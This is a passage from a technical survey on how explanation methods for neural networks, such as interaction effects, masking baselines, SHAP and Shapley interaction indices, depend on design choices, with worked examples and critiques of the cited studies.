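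In either case, a list of interactions extracted from one version of a prompt may not hold for a version with different capitalization.

### Recurring patterns may still be wrong

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) examines whether the interactions behind a correct answer make sense. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers marked the phrases in criminal cases as relevant to a defendant's verdict, irrelevant, or forbidden (for example, descriptions of what somebody else did). The study counts an AND effect as reliable only if it includes a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. It concludes that over half of the interactions in four language models were unreasonable grounds for the verdict, even though the models' answers looked correct.

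This rule is very strict for large sets. In the study's main example, four of the ten phrases are relevant, two are irrelevant and four are forbidden. Only 60 of the 1,023 possible AND interactions could pass, so one chosen at random would fail 94% of the time. The rule also rejects an effect in which a phrase about one defendant correctly lowers the score for another. The exact proportion of bad interactions is therefore doubtful, but the examples show that an interaction can be salient and legally irrelevant. An irrelevant association that several models learned would pass every test of recurrence.

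### Who has tested recurrence

Almost all of this evidence comes from one research group. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is the corresponding author of every study in this section except the one on prompt sensitivity. Wen Shen of Tongji University, who led that study, co-authored the group's 2024 sparsity proof. Ren and colleagues count more than 30 papers in the group's theory of interactions.

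That is no reason to dismiss the results, several of which are unfavorable to the group's own method. Chen and colleagues, for instance, showed that it is unstable. But the studies share many choices, including about ten variables per input, a fixed baseline and the same search for small effects. A flaw in any of these could recur across papers, much as a masking artifact recurs across networks. Independent replications with other code and other ways of masking would add more than another study of the same design.

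### From shared outputs to shared mechanisms

Zhang and colleagues suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than individual neurons because interactions, unlike neurons, transfer between networks. But the comparison favors interactions, because researchers label them with input variables that are defined identically for both networks. They can therefore match "not" AND "good" in one network with the same interaction in the other. Neurons have no common labels, so neuron 12 in one network has no natural counterpart in another.

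Interactions depend only on a network's outputs, so they can also match in two networks that work differently inside. Ren and colleagues accept that a network can have an AND effect without containing any neuron that computes an AND.

The transfer studies compare only outputs, so they cannot locate a mechanism. To do that, researchers have to intervene inside the network. For example, they could switch off a group of neurons and check whether the effect of "not" and "good" disappears while the other effects remain. If the same intervention worked on the corresponding parts of a second network, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism.

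## How does the choice of mask change the explanation?

A network can only compute its output from a complete input, so to compute an output with a word or other part removed, we have to put something in its place. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) characterizes 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, by how they remove variables, which model behavior they explain, and how they summarize each variable's influence.

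Changing how variables are removed can change an explanation even if the network stays the same. The table for "not very good" used a neutral stand-in, so the fully masked text scored 0. If a different stand-in lowers the score by 1 for each word it replaces, the fully masked text scores −3, while the complete phrase still scores −1. The AND effects become +1 for "very", +4 for "good", −4 for "not" and "good", and +1 for "very" and "good". "Not" no longer has an effect of its own. Universal matching holds with either stand-in.

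### The usual stand-ins

| Stand-in | What it assumes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, such as black pixels | Zero carries no information | Zero may be an extreme or meaningful value, and black patches add edges |
| Mean over the dataset | An average value is neutral | Gray patches add edges, and no real input may have the mean value |
| Blur | The information is in the fine detail | Coarse shapes and colors remain |
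| Marginal sampling (values from other inputs chosen at random) | The variables are independent | The result can be an impossible combination |
| Conditional sampling (values that fit the variables kept) | Someone can model how the variables depend on each other | It is costly and approximate, and it can credit variables that the network ignores |
| Replaced hidden features | A block of features in an early layer represents one image patch | Neighboring features may still carry information about the patch |
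| Neutral token or embedding | The network treats the token as empty | The token may never have appeared in training |

Masking a variable with any fixed baseline value changes nothing if the variable already equals that value, so every interaction that involves the variable is zero. For example, with a baseline of zero, an applicant's record of zero missed payments gets no credit for a loan approval, even if it was the main reason.

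Researchers who extract interactions have used several of these stand-ins. For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues replace a block of early-layer features with a fixed vector that has one value per channel. This avoids painting squares on the image, but each early feature depends on a small neighborhood of pixels, so features just outside the block still reflect part of the masked patch. For point clouds, they move all the points of a masked part to the center of the cloud. *Technical Report* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean over different inputs, except in language models, where it uses a special embedding.

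*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* replaces words with a mask token and describes this as free of out-of-distribution artifacts, meaning signals unlike anything in the training data. This is doubtful for models trained only to continue text, because their training text generally contains no mask token.

### One function, two explanations

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, use a function of two variables to show how much depends on the baseline values:

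f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3)

Here w is a constant. The input to explain is x_p = 3 and x_q = 4, where the function returns w. The table compares baseline values of 2 and 3 with baseline values of 1 and 1.

| | Baselines 2 and 3 | Baselines 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both masked | 0 | 2w |
| Output with only p kept | 0 | −2w |
| Output with only q kept | 0 | −w |
| Output with both kept | w | w |
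| Constant | 0 | 2w |
| Effect of p | 0 | −4w |
| Effect of q | 0 | −3w |
| Effect of p and q together | w | 6w |
| Shapley value of p | w/2 | −w |
| Shapley value of q | w/2 | 0 |

The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its variables, so with the second pair of baselines p gets −4w + 3w = −w and q gets −3w + 3w = 0. In both columns, the effects add up to the function's output on each of the four masked inputs.

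Ren and colleagues regard 2 and 3 as the correct baseline values because either one makes a factor, and therefore the whole product, zero. They call the other Shapley values incorrect. But the second column correctly describes how the output changes from 2w to w as x_p rises from 1 to 3 and x_q from 1 to 4. It is wrong only as a description of what happens when the variables are absent, and the function itself doesn't define which input values count as absent.

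The formula can also be expanded to w(x_p·x_q − 3x_p − 2x_q + 6). With baseline values of 0, the four effects are 12w, −9w, −8w and 6w, which are the four terms of the expanded formula at the input (3, 4). The two forms are equivalent, and each corresponds to a different choice of baselines.

Ren and colleagues prove that, for functions that are a single product of this kind, m′ wrong baseline values can turn the one true interaction into as many as 2^m′ interactions, counting the constant. Masking a variable with its correct baseline value makes the product zero, so an interaction can be nonzero only if it includes every variable whose baseline is correct. It may include or omit each of the other m′ variables, which gives 2^m′ possible interactions. For a product of five variables with three wrong baselines, there can be one interaction of order two, three of order three, three of order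 four and one of order five.

The theorem shows how a bad mask can complicate an explanation, but not that a real network has a correct mask. A trained network is not a single product, and a variable may have no value that removes all its interactions.

### Learning the baseline values

Ren and colleagues define the best baseline values as the ones that produce the fewest salient interactions over a set of inputs. Counting all the interactions would take too long, so they rely on the theorem, which implies that wrong baselines break a high-order interaction into many low-order ones. They penalize the contributions that variables make when few others are present, because these contributions consist entirely of low-order interactions. They then adjust the baseline values by gradient descent. On one graphics card, this took about an hour for a table with 12 columns and almost four hours for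 CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs.

They first tested the method on 100 synthetic formulas in which every correct baseline value was 0 or 1, and counted a learned value as right if it was within 0.5 of the correct one. Between 98.1% and 98.7% of the values were right. Always answering 0 would have been right for 187 of the 217 variables (86%) in the 20 formulas that the paper lists as examples, so chance is a poor comparison. On a second set of formulas, taken from earlier work, 87% to 92% of the learned values were right. Always choosing the lower value would have been right 67% of the time, so the method does recover something that a constant guess misses.

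For images, they used a residual ratio, which compares the total strength of the interactions in the masked image with the total in the original, after subtracting the strength found in white noise. A good mask should have a low ratio, because it removes existing interactions without creating new ones. They tested 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 20 CIFAR-10 photographs, dividing each image into 8 × 8 squares and masking some squares at random.

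| Mask | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baselines | 0.22 | 0.12 |

When the mask was zeros, partly masked digits had stronger interactions than complete ones. The mean was the best of the standard masks on digits but the worst of all masks on photographs, so a mask that works on one dataset may not work on another. The low ratios of the learned baselines are less informative because Ren and colleagues trained these baselines to weaken interactions, and the ratio measures their strength.

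The tests of Shapley values have a similar problem. On formulas built from sums, differences and products, the learned baselines gave the right Shapley value for every variable, compared with 83% for zeros, 73% for means and 66% for one version of conditional sampling. But Ren and colleagues determined the right values by interpreting each formula with the fewest possible interactions. They acknowledge that 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1) could count as three interactions instead of two, and choose two by Occam's razor.

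They also built decision trees for digits whose correct Shapley values were easy to work out. The learned baselines gave 96.8% accuracy and the other masks about 93%. With a slightly different splitting rule in the trees, all the masks scored between 90.8% and 90.9%, so the advantage depended on the test model.

For a network that predicts income, occupation ranked above marital status when the learned baselines were used. Ren and colleagues remark that this agrees with life experience, but that agreement is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

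### Does the choice of mask create the sparsity?

If researchers choose the mask that gives the fewest interactions, the small number they find is partly a result of that choice. In an extreme case, suppose they explain the input (3, 4) in the two-variable example using 3 and 4 as the baseline values. Masking then changes nothing, so the output is always w and the explanation is a constant with no interactions. This explanation is useless, even though it is sparser than the one that Ren and colleagues consider correct.

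Using the same baselines for many inputs largely prevents this. For the input (5, 7), baselines of 3 and 4 give a constant and three interactions, while baselines of 2 and 3 still give only one interaction. Ren and colleagues add up the interactions over a set of inputs, but they also let each input have its own baselines, which can bring the problem back.

In one experiment, the researchers learned baseline values starting from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a network. For one digit classifier, the baselines' distance from the clean image fell from 2.33 to 0.43. The researchers count this as a success because the baselines had removed the attack. But using these baselines to explain the clean digit would replace each masked part with something very similar, so masking would remove little.

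Ren and colleagues defend their criterion with Occam's razor, arguing that the simplest set of interactions may come closest to the essence of the network's logic. The theorem about products gives this some support because it shows that wrong baselines tend to create extra interactions. If one set of baselines gives short explanations for many different inputs, it therefore probably reflects a real regularity in the function. They also found that interactions had an average strength of 0.23 in white noise and 5.53 in a normal image, which fits the idea that an input without information should trigger few interactions.

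The sparsity a mask can create is also limited. With ten variables and one baseline number for each, the optimizer can adjust only ten numbers, while each input has 1,024 outputs. Ten is probably far too few to make a table of unrelated numbers sparse. The optimizer has more freedom when each variable is a patch or an embedding made up of many numbers.

Simplicity doesn't always determine the answer, however. In the formula

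(a − 0.5)(b − 3)(c + 2) + (a + 0.5)(d − 3)(e + 2)

a baseline of 0.5 for a switches off the first product and a baseline of −0.5 switches off the second. Ren and colleagues give this example themselves and treat the two values as equivalent. The choice still matters to a reader, because it decides which group of variables gets extra interactions.

The missing comparison of trained and untrained networks would also show how much the search contributes, provided that researchers put equal effort into learning baselines for both. Fixing the mask before extracting any interactions would remove the problem, but the mask might suit the network badly.

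### Masked inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with black squares is unlike the photographs an image classifier learned from. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs and ran them through a ResNet-50 classifier. Its predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. By the time a quarter of an image was black, the predictions had little to do with what remained visible. The predictions often changed even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. They call this distortion missingness bias.

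The bias also affects explanations. They ran LIME on the same network with eight different mask colors and compared the patches it ranked highest. The explanations agreed with each other hardly more than random ones would. Then they blacked out the top-ranked patches to see how quickly the network's prediction changed, a common test of explanations. LIME's explanation of the network did no better than a random explanation or one made for a different network.

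*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly found a tumor in a brain scan but classified the scan as healthy after irrelevant parts were masked and the tumor was left visible. An explanation based on that output would treat the irrelevant parts as evidence for a tumor.

These explanations are still accurate in one sense, because for a single trained network, replacing the words certainly caused the change in output. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data. Suppose someone trains a network to judge the sentiment of single words and then explains it with a mask token. Every explanation compares the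 network's score for a word with its score for the mask token, which never appeared in training. The mask token's score depends largely on the random starting parameters and other training settings, so the explanation does too.

Even if this objection is right, universal matching still holds, but the outputs that the interactions match may be less relevant. If most rows of the table describe inputs that the network was never trained to handle, an exact account of the table may explain little about how the network normally works. Madsen and colleagues' validity condition excludes such cases by requiring that training covered the altered inputs.

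### Better masks and better-prepared networks

Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and measured how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa lost on two classification tasks. A mask token and an attention mask, which makes the network ignore a word's position, lowered accuracy the least. Replacing the word's embedding with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more. Averaging over realistic replacement words was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. This is surprising because realistic words should resemble the training data most closely. A possible reason is that they can change the text's meaning, and with it the correct answer.

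The best remedy in these tests was to train the network on a second copy of each text as well, with the same label but most words removed, usually keeping between 5% and 50% of them. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between masks almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average. Explanations of networks trained this way often scored worse on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which suggests that unfamiliar masked inputs had inflated the earlier scores.

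Jain and colleagues found that similar training greatly reduced the bias in ResNets. They also tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a collection of patches and can run with some of them missing. When patches were dropped, its answers stayed related to the visible part of the image. Dropping patches requires no mask color, so LIME's explanations could no longer vary with it. A more informative result was that the network's own explanation did better than random ones when the top-ranked patches were removed.

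Retraining takes a lot of compute, and outsiders who can only query a model cannot do it. Sridhar and colleagues instead propose MCal, which adjusts the model's output by multiplying the vector of class scores by a matrix and adding a constant vector. They fit the matrix and vector so that the adjusted prediction on a masked input agrees with the model's original prediction on the complete input. The fitting problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

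The measure of bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model chooses each class on masked inputs and on complete inputs, which is zero if the frequencies are equal. Retraining brought the divergence below 0.03 on three sets of medical images and below 0.01 on three medical tables, but left it at 0.15 to 0.17 on two sets of medical exam questions. MCal often did better than retraining. Using a model's built-in support for missing values did not always help, and for a tree-based model it increased the bias on two of the tables.

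The measure is weak for this purpose, because a model that ignored its masked inputs and answered at random, with the right frequencies, would have no bias. MCal also changes what LIME and SHAP explain, from the original model to the model together with its correction. If an organization deploys only the original model, a faithful explanation of the corrected one does not explain the model in use. An explanation of a retrained copy has the same problem.

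### True to the model or true to the data

For tables of data, the main dispute is between marginal and conditional sampling. Both replace the single baseline value with an average over many. Let x_S stand for the values of the variables kept. The two value functions are

marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, x′) with x′ drawn from all inputs

conditional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, x′) with x′ drawn from inputs that share the values x_S

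where x′ holds the values of the other variables. If the variables are independent, the two are equal.

Suppose a network returns the value in column A, which is 0 or 1, and ignores column B. In the data, B always equals A, and each value occurs half the time. The outputs for an input with a 1 in both columns are as follows.

| Columns kept | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
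| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

With marginal sampling, A has an effect of +0.5 and B has none. With conditional sampling, A and B each have an effect of +0.5 and their interaction is −0.5, so both get a Shapley value of 0.25. B gets credit because we can infer A from it. The interaction comes entirely from the data, since the network never combines the two columns.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in a real dataset. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use.

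"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. In a test on a model of loan defaults, each applicant's highest-ranked features were changed to average values. Using the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than using the conditional one, so the marginal ranking would be more useful to a rejected applicant. A second test simulated how cancer samples respond to a drug, with 40 of 1,000 genes as the true causes. The conditional ranking found more of the true genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

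Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the strongest case for conditional sampling. They trained a network to predict income, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on the sex column. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but its conditional value was similar to the original's. An auditor who relied on the marginal value could therefore miss a bias that the network reproduces through other columns.

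They also tested detectors of unusual data points, where the correct explanation was known. In each unusual point, five of the 20 variables broke the usual correlations, and an explanation counted as correct if those five had the largest Shapley values. Marginal explanations failed in a quarter of cases with little noise and in two-thirds with more noise, while conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal method mixes values from different inputs, which itself breaks correlations, so it created unusual points of its own.

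Frye and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs on real data always get the same conditional explanation, even if they differ everywhere else. They see this as an advantage, but it is a faithfulness problem for someone who wants to know what a particular network would do if one column changed. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, concludes that the conditional approach is causally unsound and prefers the marginal one. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, objects that marginal values rely on implausible combinations of features, where the model's output has little practical meaning.

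The marginal and conditional values can both be correct because they measure different things. In the income example, changing only the column for sex did not affect the adjusted network's outputs, but knowing a person's sex helped to predict those outputs. If faithfulness means agreement with what the network does, the marginal value is closer to the definition, but a check for indirect discrimination needs the conditional value.

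Masking methods also differ in how easily others can check their results. With a fixed baseline, anyone can reproduce a row of the table by running the network once. Marginal sampling requires a set of real inputs and many runs. Conditional sampling also requires knowing how the variables depend on each other. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown, so researchers have to approximate it. Interactions would still match every row exactly, but the rows would be estimates that depend on both the network and a second model.

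## What do Shapley values keep, and what do they lose?

For an input with ten variables, interactions can preserve all 1,024 outputs, but the list of interactions is long. Shapley values reduce the table to ten numbers, one per variable, which loses most of this information. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. In an explanation, the members are the input variables, and the earnings are the difference between the network's outputs for the original input and the fully masked input.

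### Averaging over every order

To find the Shapley values for "not very good", we start from the fully masked text, restore the words one at a time, and record how much each word changes the score. We can restore the three words in six orders.

| Order of return | "not" | "very" | "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| not, good, very | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
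| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| very, good, not | −5 | 0 | +4 | −1 |
| good, not, very | −5 | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| good, very, not | −5 | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

In general, the Shapley value of variable i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i.

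Game theorists justify this average with four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the output for the original input minus the output for the fully masked one.
- Symmetry: two variables that add the same amount to every set of other variables get the same value.
- Dummy: a variable that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if the output is a sum of two functions, each variable's value is the sum of its values for the two functions.

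Only the Shapley value satisfies all four, and interactions give a short proof. Take a function that returns c when all the variables in a set S are present, and 0 otherwise. The variables outside S get nothing, by the dummy axiom. Those inside S are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes the shares add up to c. Each member therefore gets c/|S|. Every table of outputs is a constant plus a sum of such functions, one for each interaction, so linearity settles the values for the whole table:

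φ_i = Σ I(S)/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain i

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit this formula to Harsanyi. In the running example, "not" gets its own effect of −1 and half of the −4 it shares with "good", for a total of −3. "Very" gets half of the +1 it shares with "good", and "good" gets 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5.

An OR effect is also divided equally among its variables, because they are interchangeable too. The AND-only, OR-only and mixed explanations of "not very good" therefore all lead to the same Shapley values. In the OR-only version, for example, "good" gets half of +4 and half of −1, which is again 1.5. The Shapley values still depend on the choice of mask.

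### A second network with the same values

The three values guarantee the total of −1, but they do not determine what the network returns when some words are missing. Suppose a second network computes

h = −3N + 0.5V + 1.5G

It has no interactions, so its Shapley values are simply its weights. They are the same as the first network's values.

| Masked input | First network | Additive network |
|---|---|---|
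| □ □ □ | 0 | 0 |
| not □ □ | −1 | −3 |
| □ very □ | 0 | 0.5 |
| □ □ good | 3 | 1.5 |
| not very □ | −1 | −2.5 |
| not □ good | −2 | −1.5 |
| □ very good | 4 | 2 |
| not very good | −1 | −1 |

The networks give the same score only for the fully masked text and the complete phrase. Deleting "good" from the phrase lowers the additive network's score by 1.5 but leaves the first network's score unchanged. Someone who has only the Shapley values can't tell whether the deletion will change the score.

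*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) argues that negation should appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and that a sentiment network without such an interaction needs fixing. The first network has this interaction, with an effect of −4, and the second does not. A developer could not tell from Shapley values which network needs fixing.

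A Shapley value of zero is also hard to interpret. The dummy axiom guarantees that an unused variable gets zero, but Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that a variable can also get zero because its interactions cancel. If "good" raised the score by 1.5 on its own instead of 3, and its interactions stayed the same, its Shapley value would be 1.5 − 2 + 0.5 = 0, even though the word would still affect the score in three ways.

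### SHAP is also a surrogate

Shapley values became a standard tool for explaining models largely through SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from a linear formula with one coefficient per variable, the same form as LIME's surrogate, and asks for three properties. Local accuracy requires the formula to match the network's output at the explained input, a condition Koriche and colleagues later called anchoring. Missingness gives no credit to a variable absent from the input. Consistency requires that if the network changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before in every context, the variable's coefficient must not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that the only linear formula with all three properties is the one whose coefficients are the Shapley values.

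They also showed that a weighted least-squares fit gives the same coefficients. The weight of a masked input that keeps the variables in S is

π(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|))

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the fully masked and the original input, so the formula must match both outputs exactly. KernelSHAP solves this regression on a sample of masked inputs. SHAP is therefore both an attribution from game theory and a fitted surrogate. LIME solves the same kind of problem with weights that its designers chose by judgment, and Lundberg and Lee note that its coefficients consequently violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

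LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original, but Shapley weighting gives nearly empty copies as much weight as nearly complete ones. With ten variables, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that, contrary to a common belief, Shapley values do not approximate the network near the input and are unrelated to its slope there.

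For three variables, all six partly masked copies have equal weight. The resulting surrogate is −3N + 0.5V + 1.5G, with a constant of zero and an R² of 0.59 over the eight rows. The unconstrained fit had the same three slopes, but its constant was 0.75 and its R² was 0.73. Its slopes are Banzhaf values, another way of dividing a payoff, in which each member of an interaction S gets I(S)/2^(|S|−1). Banzhaf and Shapley values coincide here because "not very good" has no interaction of order three. If it had one, a third of that interaction would be added to each word's Shapley value and a quarter to its Banzhaf value.

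SHAP values add up to the prediction for every network, however badly the linear formula fits the other masked inputs. Users sometimes find this reassuring, but it is not evidence of a good fit.

### From 1,023 numbers to ten

With ten variables, the table contains 1,023 independent numbers after we subtract the output for the fully masked input, and the Shapley values reduce these to ten. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) sets out how much of the rest we can recover by averaging the marginal contributions in other ways.

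A semivalue is a weighted average of a variable's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on how many variables are already present. Shapley and Banzhaf values are examples. Fried shows that all semivalues together determine, for each variable and each order, only the sum of the interactions of that order that include the variable. Ten variables and ten orders give 100 such sums, but the ten sums for order ten are equal, so only 91 are independent. For n variables, the number is n² − n + 1. Game theorists had already established this count, and Fried expresses it in terms of interactions.

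For three variables the formula gives seven, which is the whole table. The running example therefore loses information only because we looked at one semivalue. From four variables onward, some networks differ in ways that no semivalue can detect. Suppose a network takes the words "hot", "coffee", "cold" and "tea" as input. It returns +1 when only "hot" and "coffee" are present, or only "cold" and "tea". It returns −1 when only "cold" and "coffee" are present, or only "hot" and "tea", and 0 for the other 12 masked copies. Each word belongs to one pair with an interaction of +1 and one with −1, so every semivalue of every word is zero. A network with the signs of all its outputs reversed would also have only zero semivalues, and so would a network that always returns 0.

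Fried also calculates how much we can recover by applying every such weighting to pairs and larger sets. The formula gives the following numbers for ten variables.

| What we compute | Independent numbers recovered, out of 1,023 |
|---|---|
| Shapley values only | 10 |
| All semivalues | 91 |
| All interaction indices up to order 2 | 336 |
| Up to order 3 | 711 |
| Up to order 4 | 981 |
| Up to order 5 | 1,023 |

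An auditor who examined single variables and pairs in this way would catch any change to the interactions among five variables but could miss a change to the interactions among six.

Fried traces the loss to the equal treatment of variables. A weighted Shapley value divides each interaction among its variables in proportion to their assigned weights. One set of weights still gives only n numbers, but the values for all positive sets of weights together determine the whole table. This is mainly of theoretical interest, since anyone who could compute so many weighted values could read the interactions directly.

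The lost information may or may not matter for a given network. Fried measures the "visibility" of a game, which is the share of its squared length in the part that semivalues can detect. For ten players, dividing the cost of an airport runway has a visibility of 0.996, weighted voting has 0.904, and a random table has only 0.089 (91/1,023). Fried concludes that Shapley values have a good reputation because they were used on games that happened to suit them, and expects them to do much worse at explaining models. This prediction is untested, because none of the games in the comparison is a neural network. Visibility also depends on whether Fried compares outputs or interactions. Switching from outputs to interactions lowers the score for the AND of four variables from 0.591 to 0.048 and raises the score for a random table from 0.089 to 0.640. The 1,024 outputs that researchers already collect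 to compute interactions would be enough to measure the visibility of a trained network.

### Putting interactions back

Several methods extend Shapley values to pairs or larger sets of inputs, up to a size the user chooses. When a network has no interactions above that size, the methods that preserve the total return exactly the network's interactions. For "not very good", with a limit of two, these methods give −1 for "not", 3 for "good", −4 for the pair "not" and "good", and 1 for the pair "very" and "good".

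The methods differ in how they handle interactions above the size limit. Suppose a network returns 60 when four words are all present, and 0 otherwise. An explanation limited to interactions of at most two words has to spread this effect over individual words and pairs.

| Method | Each word | Each pair | 1 word kept | 2 kept | 3 kept | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
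| Shapley values | 15 | – | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Shapley interaction index | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 | 105 | 180 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| n-Shapley values | −15 | 20 | −15 | −10 | 15 | 60 |
| Faith-Shap | −12 | 18 | −12 | −6 | 18 | 60 |

The Shapley interaction index is the oldest of these extensions. It keeps linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but violates efficiency because it adds pair effects to the ordinary Shapley values without adjusting those values. In this example, its effects add up to 180 instead of the 60 that efficiency requires. It replaces efficiency with a recursive axiom, which derives the effect of a larger set from the effects of smaller ones.

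Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index to restore efficiency. Their additional axiom, interaction distribution, requires that an interaction above the limit be divided only among sets of the largest permitted size. The six pairs therefore share the 60 equally, and the single words get none of it. Effects below the limit keep their exact values, and the sets at the limit receive everything else.

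Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values (n is the highest permitted order, not the number of variables) correct the Shapley interaction index at each step so that the effects add up again. They equal the Shapley values when n is one and the Harsanyi interactions when n reaches the number of variables, so a user can move from one kind of explanation to the other by raising n.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from the regression instead. They keep the Shapley weights, add products of variables up to the permitted order, and find the formula with the smallest weighted squared error. They prove that only one set of weights gives an index of this kind that satisfies the extended versions of all four axioms. Weighting all masked inputs equally gives a Banzhaf version, which does not satisfy efficiency. It satisfies a weaker property, that when a user treats two variables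 as one, the merged variable gets the sum of their separate values.

Three methods in the table (Shapley-Taylor, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap) satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, yet they divide the same effect in three different ways. These axioms determine a unique answer for individual variables but not for interactions. Each method therefore needs a further principle, and users have to decide which principle they find convincing.

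Of these principles, the regression is the most relevant to faithfulness because it concerns agreement with the network's outputs. Tsai and colleagues give an example with 11 players who earn nothing unless at least two take part. Each participant then adds 1, and each pair of participants subtracts 0.2. The total for all 11 is zero, so every Shapley value is zero, even though groups of five or six earn 3. The Shapley-Taylor index is also zero for every player and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each player 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to generate the payoffs.

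"Most faithful" here means the smallest weighted average error. In the four-word example, Faith-Shap has a lower average error than n-Shapley values but a higher maximum error (18 versus 15). Neither method limits the maximum error in advance.

### Axioms for dividing money

The axioms come from the problem of dividing a payoff. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) dispute that they are reasonable requirements for an explanation. They focus on linearity, which a game-theory textbook they quote calls "mathematically convenient". Without linearity, we could give every word that affects the score of "not very good" an equal share of −1/3 and still satisfy the other three axioms. Linearity rules this out, but it is about sums of games, which may not matter to someone who wants to understand one network.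 Kumar and colleagues accept that linearity gives sensible results for additive models, but object to applying it to models that are not additive.

Their main example is a product of independent variables with mean zero. If we mask a variable by averaging over its possible values, the output is zero whenever any variable is masked, so all the variables get equal shares. For inputs of 10, 1 and 1, each share is 10/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make a similar complaint about x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂. With both inputs at 2 and baseline values of 0, the Shapley value gives each variable half the output, while integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of it. The results differ because integrated gradients uses the function's slope between the baseline and the input. The four masked outputs are symmetric in the two variables, so they provide no basis for favoring x₁, whether we use them to compute Shapley values or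 interactions.

Equal shares also make the values depend on what counts as a variable. Kumar and colleagues show this for conditional sampling, where knowing a copy of a column is equivalent to knowing the column itself. If the expected output is 6 when we know both columns A and B, and 0 otherwise, A and B each get 3. If the data also contain an exact copy of B, A gets 4 while B and its copy get 1 each, although the model's predictions on real data have not changed.

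Another objection is that people want explanations they can act on. Kumar and colleagues consider the model 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is +2. This person might infer that a higher x would raise the score further, but 2 is already the maximum. The Shapley value correctly compares the score with the average, but it doesn't indicate what to change. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP values but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

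Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, direct their criticism at efficiency. Their example has eight on-off variables:

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

x₄ has a Shapley value of 3.25 and x₈ has one of 2.5, although x₈ can contribute 7 and x₄ only 4. Three other variables can almost replace x₈, so they share the credit with it. Chang and colleagues think this undervalues x₈. They propose rewriting each Shapley value as the variable's effect on its own plus a weighted sum of its pairwise interactions in different contexts, then dropping the negative interactions. This gives x₈ a value of 7 and x₄ a value of 4.

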